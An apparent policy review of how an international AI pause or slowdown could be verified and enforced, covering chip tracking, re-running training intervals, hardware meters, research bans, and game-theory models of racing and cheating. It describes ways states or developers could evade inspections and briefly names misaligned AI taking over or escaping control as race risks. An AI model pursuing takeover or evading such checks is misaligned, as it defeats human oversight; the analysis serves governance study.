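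*Introducing Plan A* says that control over new chips would be easy to establish, because all the important companies and factories are in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of them. Friedman replies that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have interests of their own and would bargain over security guarantees, access to technology and exemptions. Chips are easy to track because there are few suppliers, but that also gives each of those governments a lot of bargaining power. An inventory without TSMC's records would be nearly useless, so Taiwan could ask for a lot in exchange for them.

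### The fear of a surveillance state

Many readers of Plan A objected that a global register of chips would lead to "Orwellian" surveillance. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules mostly apply to large companies. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips, and eventually either the United States or China could remotely stop the chips from working.

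The essay compares this to how the United States regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies have to register, keep their stock secure and submit to inspections, which is a nuisance but has not created a police state. By the essay's guess, Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries for burdensome regulation. It adds that hardly anyone complained about surveillance in January 2026, when the American government began requiring chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and send chips to outside laboratories for testing, as part of a policy of selling some chips to China.

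People would not need a licence for a phone or a laptop. An H100 costs about $40,000, and consumer chips are much worse at training AI, even in large numbers. Plan A estimates that a frontier training run would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could gather in secret. It suggests that governments tax consumer devices, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI, if production seemed likely to reach about twice today's level. The essay accepts that Plan A's ban on releasing the weights of new models would be a real loss of freedom, but nobody would search people's computers for the weights of old models.

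This is a convincing defence of rules for large data centres. It is less convincing for the search for small hidden sites, which depends on informants, interviews and perhaps on watching where AI researchers work. It is also less convincing for a long halt, because algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed for training. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that once a computer of the size a university might own could train a dangerous model, anyone might be hiding one, and that stopping the technology from reaching that point could take measures that look authoritarian. It proposes finishing the slowdown within a few decades, before the technology gets that far. The problem would arise much sooner under MIRI's halt, which would begin by registering clusters of 16 chips.

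## Checking what the chips and the researchers do

An inspector can count every chip in a data centre without learning whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a more capable model. Finding out is much harder than putting a camera over a server rack, because it takes evidence about code, data and weights, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another, and says it should work without exposing AI systems or trade secrets.

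### Checking a declared training run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four questions. It covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for months. Owners would declare what their chips are doing, and inspectors would check the declarations.

| Question | What a cheat might do | How inspectors might find out |
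|---|---|---|
| Did the declared work happen as described? | Claim to have used approved data but train on something else | Repeat random parts of the training |
| Does the declared work follow the rules? | Declare it honestly and hope nobody notices a missing approval | Test the model, data and code |
| Does it account for all the computing time? | Run a second, secret job on the same chips | Measure power use and network traffic |
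| Are there any other large clusters? | Build a hidden data centre | Track chips from the factory and talk to staff |

Anyone who cheats will choose the violation that is easiest to hide. If inspectors would catch 90% of false training records but only 30% of hidden data centres, better checks on the records would do little to prevent cheating.

Suppose a company declares that it trained a model of GPT-4's size, using 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 H100s for 30 days. It saved the model's weights at 1,000 points during training, and it gives inspectors access to these copies, the code and the data. The inspectors pick 50 of the 1,000 intervals at random. For each, they load the weights from the start of the interval, train on the declared data and check whether the result roughly matches the weights saved at the end. Repeating this 5% of the run would take 1,000 chips about 15 days. If the company secretly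 used other data for a tenth of the run, the inspectors would have a 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, chance of missing it. If it did so for only a hundredth of the run, they would miss it 60% of the time.

These odds hold only if a false interval always fails the test. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might forge results it never computed, so inspectors would also need tests to detect forgeries.

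Next, the inspectors test the finished model and search the data for anything forbidden, such as certain biological sequences. Then they check whether the run needed 30 days. If power readings suggest that 24 would have been enough, six days of work by 10,000 chips are unaccounted for, enough for a secret run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the upper limit under MIRI's halt. The company might just have written slow code, and the inspectors would have to decide whether that explains the extra time.

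No company would want to hand its weights to a rival government for these tests. Baker and colleagues suggest a jointly guarded cluster, where the inspectors supply and run the computers and the company guards the room around them. The company also controls what leaves, and might let out only a "pass" or "fail" result even though a lot of information can go in.

The evidence could come from the chips themselves, from devices that tap the cables between them, or from sensors that measure their power use. It could also come from whistleblowers, interviews and spies. Chips that report on their own work would give the clearest evidence, but security features on chips have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Replacing four million insecure H100s would cost about $120 billion. Separate devices can go into existing data centres, but they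 have to infer what a chip is doing from outside, which leaves a margin of error within which cheating can go undetected.

Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with work on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 on Gemini, so many people might talk about a secret project of that size. Nobody knows how well these methods would work against a small, carefully vetted team. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually become confident that others were complying, but they expect that cheats will be able to get around the technical checks until researchers have done much more work on those checks.

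### Which tools exist

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some appear at more than one level of readiness because they exist in a simple form but not a secure one.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ready now | Cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring, on-site inspections, and software that recognises training when the customer cooperates |
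| Needs engineering but no basic research | Identity checks on cloud customers, a chip registry, location checks in software, and outside limits on the networks between chips |
| No working prototype | Tamper-resistant FLOP meters on chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and chips that stop working when a licence expires |
| Only an idea | Chips that start a large run only after several governments sign for it |

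Describing these checks as "ready now" can be misleading. Software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work. The H100 chip already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware.

Apart from on-site inspections, the mechanisms a treaty would most need are mostly the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that FLOP meters and similar features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread to enough chips. If the work began in 2026, it would finish between about 2032 and 2034, but Plan A has frontier training resume in January 2030.

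Ansari argues that the chips would not have to be tamper-proof if tampering left traces that inspectors could find, as with the seals on nuclear material. Even a government could not secretly alter thousands of chips one at a time, but it could plant a flaw in the design or at the factory that would affect every chip in a production run.

Simpler devices might be ready much sooner. In July, MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* described a working prototype that caps the speed of the connections between chips, so the chips can still serve models but can't do large-scale training. The prototype allowed image and video generation. It also withstood basic attempts to get around it, including the use of DiLoCo, a training method designed for slow connections, but a foreign intelligence agency would try harder.

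*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that developers would need at least a year to find ways around measures to slow training. Governments could use that time to develop more secure measures. The guess does not hold if AI is already speeding up research a lot, which is also when governments would be most likely to want an agreement.

Reinforcement learning is a particular problem because a model's practice attempts look like ordinary use. A developer could generate the attempts on chips approved only for inference and smuggle them out to train a model elsewhere. One proposed defence is to recompute the site's outputs and block anything the declared model would not have produced, which would leave almost no room for hidden data.

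### Why ideas are harder to police than chips

A research ban like the one in MIRI's agreement is difficult to enforce because a researcher can memorize a better training method and take it elsewhere. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how anyone could check compliance with such a ban, but leaves open exactly what the ban should cover.

Small experiments would be very hard to find. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. MIRI's proposed halt would require registration only above 16 H100s.

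But researchers can't tell from a small experiment whether an idea will work in a large model, and many ideas don't. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They could account for less than a hundredfold of it at small scales, and much of the rest appeared only as training runs got bigger. A covert team might therefore have many promising ideas but no way to find out which ones work in large models.

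A secret project would also need researchers with rare skills. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, few enough for governments to notice if many of the best ones changed jobs or disappeared from public view. Making the research a crime would deter most of them and their investors. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

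The paper lists 28 possible measures, eight of them aimed at covert projects. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the American Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers' families, interview researchers, run sting operations in which an agent pretends to recruit for a secret laboratory, or authorise searches at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows similar inspections, but no country has ever requested one.

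Twelve more measures apply to known organisations, such as today's AI companies. Auditors could work there full time, as inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could read all the code and alert a person only when they found something that looked forbidden, which would protect most trade secrets. Researchers could be required to register their plans in advance. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also make it harder for deliberate violators to plead ignorance.

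Most of the other measures concern what runs on monitored chips. One that looks especially useful is having inspectors review the code for every big training run and ask where any new method came from. A covert team that develops a better method on a few hidden chips will want a large cluster to exploit it, and under this rule it can't use the big clusters without revealing its work, although it can still use whatever chips it has hidden.

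These measures could do a lot of harm, because a government that can search researchers' homes and read their messages to look for banned AI work can use the same powers against its critics. Scher acknowledges this and considers whistleblower programmes among the least dangerous options. They are also among the easiest to start, so they make a sensible first step.

### When AI does the research

Most of these methods depend on a covert project needing scarce experts. If AI models could do all the research, the project would need only the weights of a capable model and some chips, and would employ fewer people who could report it. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem, since they could be used to run the AI researchers and test their ideas.

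This change has already begun at OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex code merged very-high-effort work on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

Inspectors would have to watch how people use AI as well as how they train it. Companies already scan conversations for forbidden uses and could fairly easily add AI research to the list, but it would be very hard to prove to a rival government that the scan covers every chip, and users could disguise their requests. Regulators could instead require chips that run only models on an approved list, but they would have to know which models can't do AI research, and no test can reliably establish that.

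Scher also suggests preventing such models from existing, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data. That might have worked well a few years ago, but it would not affect the models companies already have.

If AIs did the research, monitoring inside a licensed data centre could be much more thorough, because recording everything an AI researcher writes raises far fewer legal and moral objections than doing the same to a person.

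Experts disagree about how much chip controls would still slow AI research once AI systems automate it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that if AI systems can keep speeding up their own improvement through software alone, they could become extremely powerful without more hardware. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a reason to doubt this, since the biggest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If that remains true, a cap on compute would also slow the search for ways around the cap.

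### How governments could lose the ability to enforce limits

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could make it impractical to restrain AI, even if governments later wanted to. Four would be reversible, including companies' political influence and governments' refusal to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as losing track of existing chips. The other five, including better training methods and the creation or release of a dangerous model, would be almost impossible to reverse.

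Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing. The absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total, because a covert project could use them even if that share were tiny. Barnett recommends that governments discourage direct chip sales to small buyers, who could instead rent computing power from large, easily monitored sites.

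Small clusters would be more dangerous if they could be linked across scattered sites to train one model. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections, according to Ansari, and one project's computers needed to synchronise only once every 38 minutes. Barnett cites a later effort that reached 72 billion parameters.

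A single cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's proposed halt would leave unregistered, would need two years to reach the upper limit on training. If splitting the training between clusters lost no efficiency, 24 such clusters, with chips worth about $12 million, could reach it in a month. Real projects would lose some efficiency, and buying 384 chips might attract attention. Governments could also limit the memory of unregistered clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that regulations must include measures like these from the start.

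Released weights are harder to deal with. A model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and the weights of the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive. A developer also cannot prove that it has deleted a model, because training produces many copies on many machines. Barnett concludes that governments should stop developers from training dangerous models at all. This is a good argument for acting early, but it assumes that somebody can recognise a dangerous model before it exists. Barnett also admits that nobody can say where the point of no return lies.

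### How long a fixed limit lasts

It is very uncertain how quickly better methods will undermine a FLOP limit. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses an older range of twofold to sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a yearly fall of 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025.

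The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds data and model size fixed and finds only about a 1.6-fold gain. The higher estimates include gains from better data and from training on the outputs of stronger models. These estimates are more relevant to enforcement, because a developer breaking the rules can use better data too.

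Suppose a government fixes the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and never lowers it. The limit stops being useful once a legal run can match a model that governments meant to prevent. If matching that model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the compute needed has to fall by a factor of 100. The number of years this takes is the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. If it falls tenfold a year, the limit stops being useful after two years.

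| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit lasts, if the model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today | Limit lasts, if it needs 10²⁷ FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 9.8 years | 14.7 years |
| 3-fold (older estimate for 2012–2023) | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60-fold (MIRI's highest estimate) | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The first column is roughly about matching today's frontier models. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, even a training run small enough to need no approval under MIRI's proposed halt could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model after four years.

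A halt should slow this decline. If a research ban cut effort to a tenth and progress fell in proportion, what would have taken two years would take 20. That is probably too optimistic, because those who carried on would be the most determined, and AI could do some of their work. The compute cap would also slow the decline if many improvements help only in larger training runs. But Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Improvements of that kind could continue under a cap.

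### What a halt needs and what a phased entry needs

Barnett argues that slowing AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. Both need chip registers, inspections and protection for whistleblowers. Checks on what the chips compute would differ more, because under a phased entry inspectors must tell permitted frontier work from forbidden work.

| Check | Halt | Phased entry |
|---|---|---|
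| Find and track chips | Needed | Needed |
| Tell training from the use of existing models | Needed; slow network connections may be enough at most sites | Needed, but much of the training is legal |
| Repeat parts of training runs | For the medium-sized runs that officials approve | For every frontier run |
| Test models against a ceiling | Useful as a sign of secret progress | Needed for every new frontier model |
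| Look for hidden research | Research that the agreement bans | Research that the companies have not published |
| Monitor what AI models are working on | Needed once existing models can do much of the research | Needed from the start |

A phased entry also needs more precise accounting of compute than a halt does. Further training usually takes less than 1% of the compute that went into the original model, according to Ansari, and it can add a lot of capability. One per cent of a permitted 10²⁶ FLOP run is 10²⁴ FLOP, so a company with a model just below the ceiling might push it over with compute that power sensors could easily miss. Under a halt, the same amount of hidden training would start from a weaker model.

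People outside the agreement can also train their own models on the outputs of permitted ones. Uren (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said in February that rivals had trained cheaper models this way. The models available to copy would stop improving under a halt, but in a phased entry companies would sell better ones every year and would have to detect customers collecting answers for a covert project.

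Plan A's research transparency makes some of this easier. If companies publish their methods, inspectors don't have to protect those methods, and thousands of outside researchers can look for mistakes or suspicious gaps. The weights and customers' conversations would still have to stay secret, so the jointly guarded clusters would be needed anyway.

The crude checks needed for a halt could be ready before more precise ones. Under Plan A, frontier training would restart before chips with secure meters were likely to be available, so in its first years the plan would depend on add-on devices, repeated training runs and people willing to report what they saw.

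## Whether states would join and keep their word

Governments will join an agreement and keep to it only if each expects to gain more from joint restraint than from a race, for as long as the restraint lasts. Inspectors can tell a government whether its rival is cheating, but they can't make either government want an agreement.

Researchers study this problem with game theory, in which each player chooses what is best for itself given what it expects the others to do. Most games about AI have two players, usually the United States and China, and each can race or hold back.

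### When racing pays

Critics of a halt usually treat the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would be better off if both held back, but each does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race. The choice can also be modeled as a stag hunt, in which a country does best by holding back if the other holds back, and by racing only if the other races. Trust matters much more in a stag hunt, because a country that expects its rival to keep a promise has no reason to break its own.

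*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how the same race can be either game. In its model, a country that holds back takes every precaution and may still be the first to build superintelligence. A country that races is more likely to get there first, but if it does, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and both countries suffer. Which game the countries are in depends on how far ahead one of them is, how much more the winner gets than the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad losing control would be. A value of 3 for the last factor means that losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

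The table applies their formula to two equally capable countries when the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Each number is what a country can expect from its own choice.

| | Cost 1, rival holds back | Cost 1, rival races | Cost 3, rival holds back | Cost 3, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Race | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.33 | −0.03 |

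A country that races against a cautious rival wins about 82% of the time. At a cost of 1, its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57, compared with 0.50 for holding back. Racing is also better against a rival that races, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 3, the expected payoff from racing against a cautious rival falls to 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.45), or 0.33, so holding back is better. Racing is still better against a rival that races, which makes this a stag hunt.

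The switch happens at a cost of about 1.6. Above a cost of about 8.9, each country should hold back even if the other races, because a small chance that a careful country wins is then worth more than an even chance of winning dangerously.

Other changes also move the switch. If the loser kept 30% of the winner's benefit, the switch would come when the cost of losing control reached 0.8, which is an argument for sharing the income from AI, as Plan A would. Greater uncertainty about the technology also helps, because it makes cutting corners less likely to decide who wins. An unequal race is harder to stop. If the leader would win 80% of the time when both countries behave alike, it will match its rival's restraint even when the cost of losing control is very low. The follower will do so only if that cost is above 3.1, since cutting corners is its best chance of winning.

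Governments act on the danger they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues think this perceived danger is rising. They cite the 2023 pause letter, the safety summits and a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity. This is weak evidence about the people who would sign a treaty, because most of it concerns researchers and the American public. It gives little indication of what Chinese leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues accept that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium.

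Under a different assumption, the harm from a disaster can also have no effect on whether countries race. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) describes a model by Tan in which a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, and is equally likely whichever of them is ahead. Each country's expected loss is then the same whether it leads or follows, so countries may race even when the race has a negative expected value for them. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the danger depends on how careful the winner is, so a country reduces it by holding back. The models differ on whether one country's restraint makes the world safer or just lets someone else cause the same disaster.

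Games like these can show which beliefs would make restraint sensible, and they refute the claim that a self-interested country must always race. But they aren't evidence of what governments actually believe. They also treat each country as a single player, although companies, armies and politicians facing elections may want different things. And the thresholds depend on numbers the modellers chose.

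### The case against racing and the realist reply

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) try to persuade people who think the race is a prisoner's dilemma. They start with the payoffs that view assumes and change them one at a time. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
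| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubting that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They assign a lower value to a mutual race because it makes several kinds of disaster more likely. Misaligned AI could take over, a small group could use aligned AI to seize power, or a country losing the race could start a war to stop the winner. Solving the alignment problem would prevent only the first of these. A race also makes safety research less useful. Discovering that a model is dangerous helps little if competition keeps everyone from stopping, and if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation.

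Racing alone is less valuable because the first country with AGI may not gain the decisive strategic advantage that people who favour racing expect, meaning enough power to dominate the rest of the world. A country that is only slightly ahead may not have that much power, and its rival could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. If AI began improving itself very quickly, the leading country might also lose control of it.

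At this point, if its rival holds back, a country does equally well by holding back or racing. Only the last change produces a stag hunt, and it assumes that countries can cooperate effectively on safety and can verify and enforce what they agree. So the argument can't by itself settle whether countries would cooperate, but it does show that even a purely self-interested country could want to.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no rival is certain to race. In 2025 they pointed to fairly low government investment in frontier AI and to the many models whose weights anyone could download. They also think that racing makes a rival more likely to race, but they don't say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to. A 2026 sequel, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung), still finds no clear sign that China is trying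 to reach superintelligence first. But government behaviour may be the wrong thing to look at, because a government can benefit from its companies' race without declaring one. In 2025 the head of Alibaba announced a path to superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment.

Realists, who think that states must protect themselves because no higher authority will, reply that a government has to plan for what its rival could do. It can't be sure what the rival intends, and intentions can change. Under the payoffs in the first table, if the harm from losing control is 3, a country does better by holding back only if it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to do the same. If losing the race were as bad as winning is good, instead of worth nothing, the game would become a stag hunt when the harm from losing control reached 4.2, instead of 1.6. Somebody who expects the loser to be conquered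 can therefore take the danger of AI seriously and still want to race.

Some people go further and say that racing is safer. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to get safety right, and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues answer that China might go to war before the United States got that far, and that an American government with superintelligence could become a dictatorship. They add that the United States, where President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", might not use its lead for safety at all.

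Realism does not always favour racing, because a government that puts survival first should avoid a race that might kill everyone, whoever wins. It also has a selfish reason to help its rivals with safety. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. This gives a government a reason to share safety research, but giving up a lead is much harder.

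### How much room a lead gives

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to work out how long a leader can stop without losing its lead. In the main example, the follower is six months behind, and about 81% of its initial progress comes from copying the leader. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up because it runs out of things to copy.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the gap is six units and the follower initially closes one unit a month, 0.8 by copying and 0.2 through its own research. At that speed it would catch up in six months. But copying slows in proportion to the gap, so when the gap has halved, the follower closes only 0.6 units a month. Catching up therefore takes ln(1 + 0.8/0.2) divided by 0.8/6, or about 12 months.

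Aschenbrenner is right that a lead gives a country some time to pause, but only a year. Using the AI Futures Project's estimates of risk, Gan puts the chance of a catastrophe at 80% if both countries race and at 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and spends the time on safety research. A joint pause of 12 months is only slightly better, at 27%, but a joint pause can last longer, and the chance falls to 7% with 24 months and 2.3% with 36.

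These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country safely develops AI at the level of top experts, perhaps because that country can then protect everyone. If the other country's AI remains dangerous until it also safely reaches that level, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. Most of the pause's benefit therefore depends on what happens afterward.

The same simulation helps judge the AI Futures Project's ideas for domestic first steps. Letting companies automate research only with older models lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68% if there is no rival. With a rival, it raises the total risk from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader late on, when models are most dangerous, and lets the rival catch up. Limiting research to 5% of compute and reserving 25% for safety, which is similar to another of the project's ideas, lowers the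 total risk to 41%. This spreads the delay over the whole period and allows more safety research.

### A pause with a clock

A joint pause creates a new temptation for either country to restart development in secret. The response window is the time its rival has to detect the restart and react before the advance becomes decisive. If the country that is behind cheats, Gan sets the window equal to the time that country needs to catch up with the halted leader.

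That window shrinks even if both countries keep their word. In the model, compute doubles every six months, whether or not anyone is using it to build better AI, and research speed doubles every year. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, while one that waits two years needs only 5.74 months, although the visible gap is the same in both cases.

Whether the two countries keep their word depends on four payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country caught cheating in time gets only 1.0, because its rival restarts too. Compared with a race, cooperation yields an extra 1.5 and successful cheating an extra 2.2. Cheating is therefore worse than cooperating if its chance of success is below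 1.5/2.2, or 68%, so inspectors need at least a 32% chance of discovering it in time.

A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to reach 32%, and monitoring costs money. Neither country will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
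| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain reaches zero at month 18.9, when the window has fallen to 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay them.

The pause would last longer, until month 25.5, if the agreement also required the follower to do as much safety research as the leader and inspectors could verify this. Cooperation would then be safer and therefore more valuable. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would last until at least month 31.8. The analysis stops there because a country that started cheating later could not catch up before the example's pause ends at month 36. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.79 months, longer than they have even at the start, so they would never agree.

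Speed also affects whether states cooperate. If the leader needed two months to restart after discovering the cheating, cooperation would end at month 10.9. The same happens if compute doubles every three months. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind can catch up in 4.4 months, so it could not reach an agreement at the original monitoring cost, though it could at half that cost.

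Even while cooperation lasts, monitoring gives weak protection against cheating. In the main example, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. By the same formula, cutting that chance of escape to 10% would take six times as much monitoring and cost more than three times what either country gains from cooperating. Few governments would accept the original risk or pay that much to reduce it.

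In the model, greater danger can also make agreement harder. The main example gives a race a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. With the AI Futures Project's much higher estimate, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than restart the race. The rival knows this, so the threat to restart does not deter it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation can then last only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In the simpler game, greater harm from losing control always favoured holding back, but that game leaves out the problem of how to respond to cheating.

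### What this means for Plan A's five-year pause

Taken literally, these results are bad for Plan A, whose pause runs from 2035 to 2040. Gan also tried a slower route to top-expert AI with a six-year pause, and cooperation still failed at about month 19, or month 28 with matched safety research.

The dates deserve little confidence because no evidence supports the values that the countries place on survival and control, and the monitoring cost is arbitrary. The example also assumes that briefly overtaking a paused rival is decisive. In the simulation, a leader that noticed nothing and restarted on schedule would still reach top-expert AI first, so this kind of cheating would not help the cheater if getting there first were what mattered.

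The cheating country in the example also runs its whole national programme in secret. Plan A's covert project, with about a thirtieth of one leading laboratory's compute, would advance much more slowly. The clock better describes a country that openly seizes its own data centres or fools the inspectors there.

Plan A makes the problem worse in two ways. Its pause begins later than the one in the example, when AI reaches the level of top experts rather than when it can automate machine-learning engineering. In the model, research at that level goes ten times as fast with the same compute. Plan A's research transparency also removes the lead that would give anyone time to respond. Gan finds that cooperation between equal countries lasts 12.4 months if a cheat needs the equivalent of a year's progress at the initial full speed to gain a decisive lead, and never starts if six months' worth is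 enough.

The general lesson about compute is more reliable than any of the dates. Plan A would let the world's compute grow up to fourfold a year, the same growth rate as in the model. If governments stopped this growth during the pause, the window would stop shrinking. But freezing compute would conflict with the AI Futures Project's preference for more chips over better methods, and it would slow the economic growth meant to keep everyone in the deal. Governments could also agree in advance to tighten inspections every year, but that only works if they are willing to pay for it.

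### When inspections reveal too much

The security risks of monitoring may matter more than its expense. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to reassure a rival can also threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a base has no forbidden missiles may also learn where its permitted ones are and how to destroy them. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal enough to help the inspecting side attack. The two sides then reach no agreement, even if both would have kept it.

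AI seems especially prone to this problem because the same chips can serve customers, train models and do military work. To prove that a data centre is not training a forbidden model, a country might have to reveal what its intelligence agencies are running there. Inspectors would also learn details of the building's power supply and guards that would help a saboteur. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the accidental release of sensitive information a central obstacle to many forms of verification.

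Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so the loss from exposed secrets is additional. In the main example, each country's gain at the start of the pause is 0.64 after subtracting those resources. A government that expected to lose more than that from the exposure of its secrets would refuse to join. By month 18, a loss of 0.04 would be enough to make it leave.

Jointly guarded clusters would ease this conflict. Keeping military computing away from commercial AI sites would also help, though each side would then have to trust that the other wasn't training models at its military sites. The conflict is more severe under a phased entry than under a halt, because inspectors have to examine the world's most valuable models closely.

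### Companies that pace themselves

Companies have a similar problem on a smaller scale. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each company chooses how fast to improve its AI, from stopping completely to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate below full speed. When the best AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits.

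They compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both companies always race. In the other, the company that is behind catches up while the leader usually waits for it, and then both advance together, only as fast as safety allows. Each pattern is an equilibrium if neither company can gain by departing from it alone.

Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and both are equilibria in between. The limits of this middle range depend on how much a company gains from its own progress (α), how much it loses from its rival's (β), and the speed of safety as a fraction of full speed (*g*). Both companies' profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) if they race than if they pace, so pacing can last only if the risk is at least that high. If its rival will race anyway, a company that slows down gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's progress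 hurts it regardless. Racing can therefore last until the risk reaches that higher limit.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. The risk is 0.9, which lies between them, so both patterns are possible. Two tied companies that start level with safety are each worth 0.40 if they pace themselves and about 0.345 if they race, measured against their initial profits. But if one company is slightly ahead and its rival always races, the leader gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down for a while. It therefore does better to keep racing, even though both companies would prefer that both pace themselves.

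This helps explain how the heads of several AI companies could all support pacing in 2026 while none had much reason to slow down first. A public commitment might help by changing what each company expects the others to do. It would not help if the companies thought the risk was low, because each would then gain by breaking the commitment.

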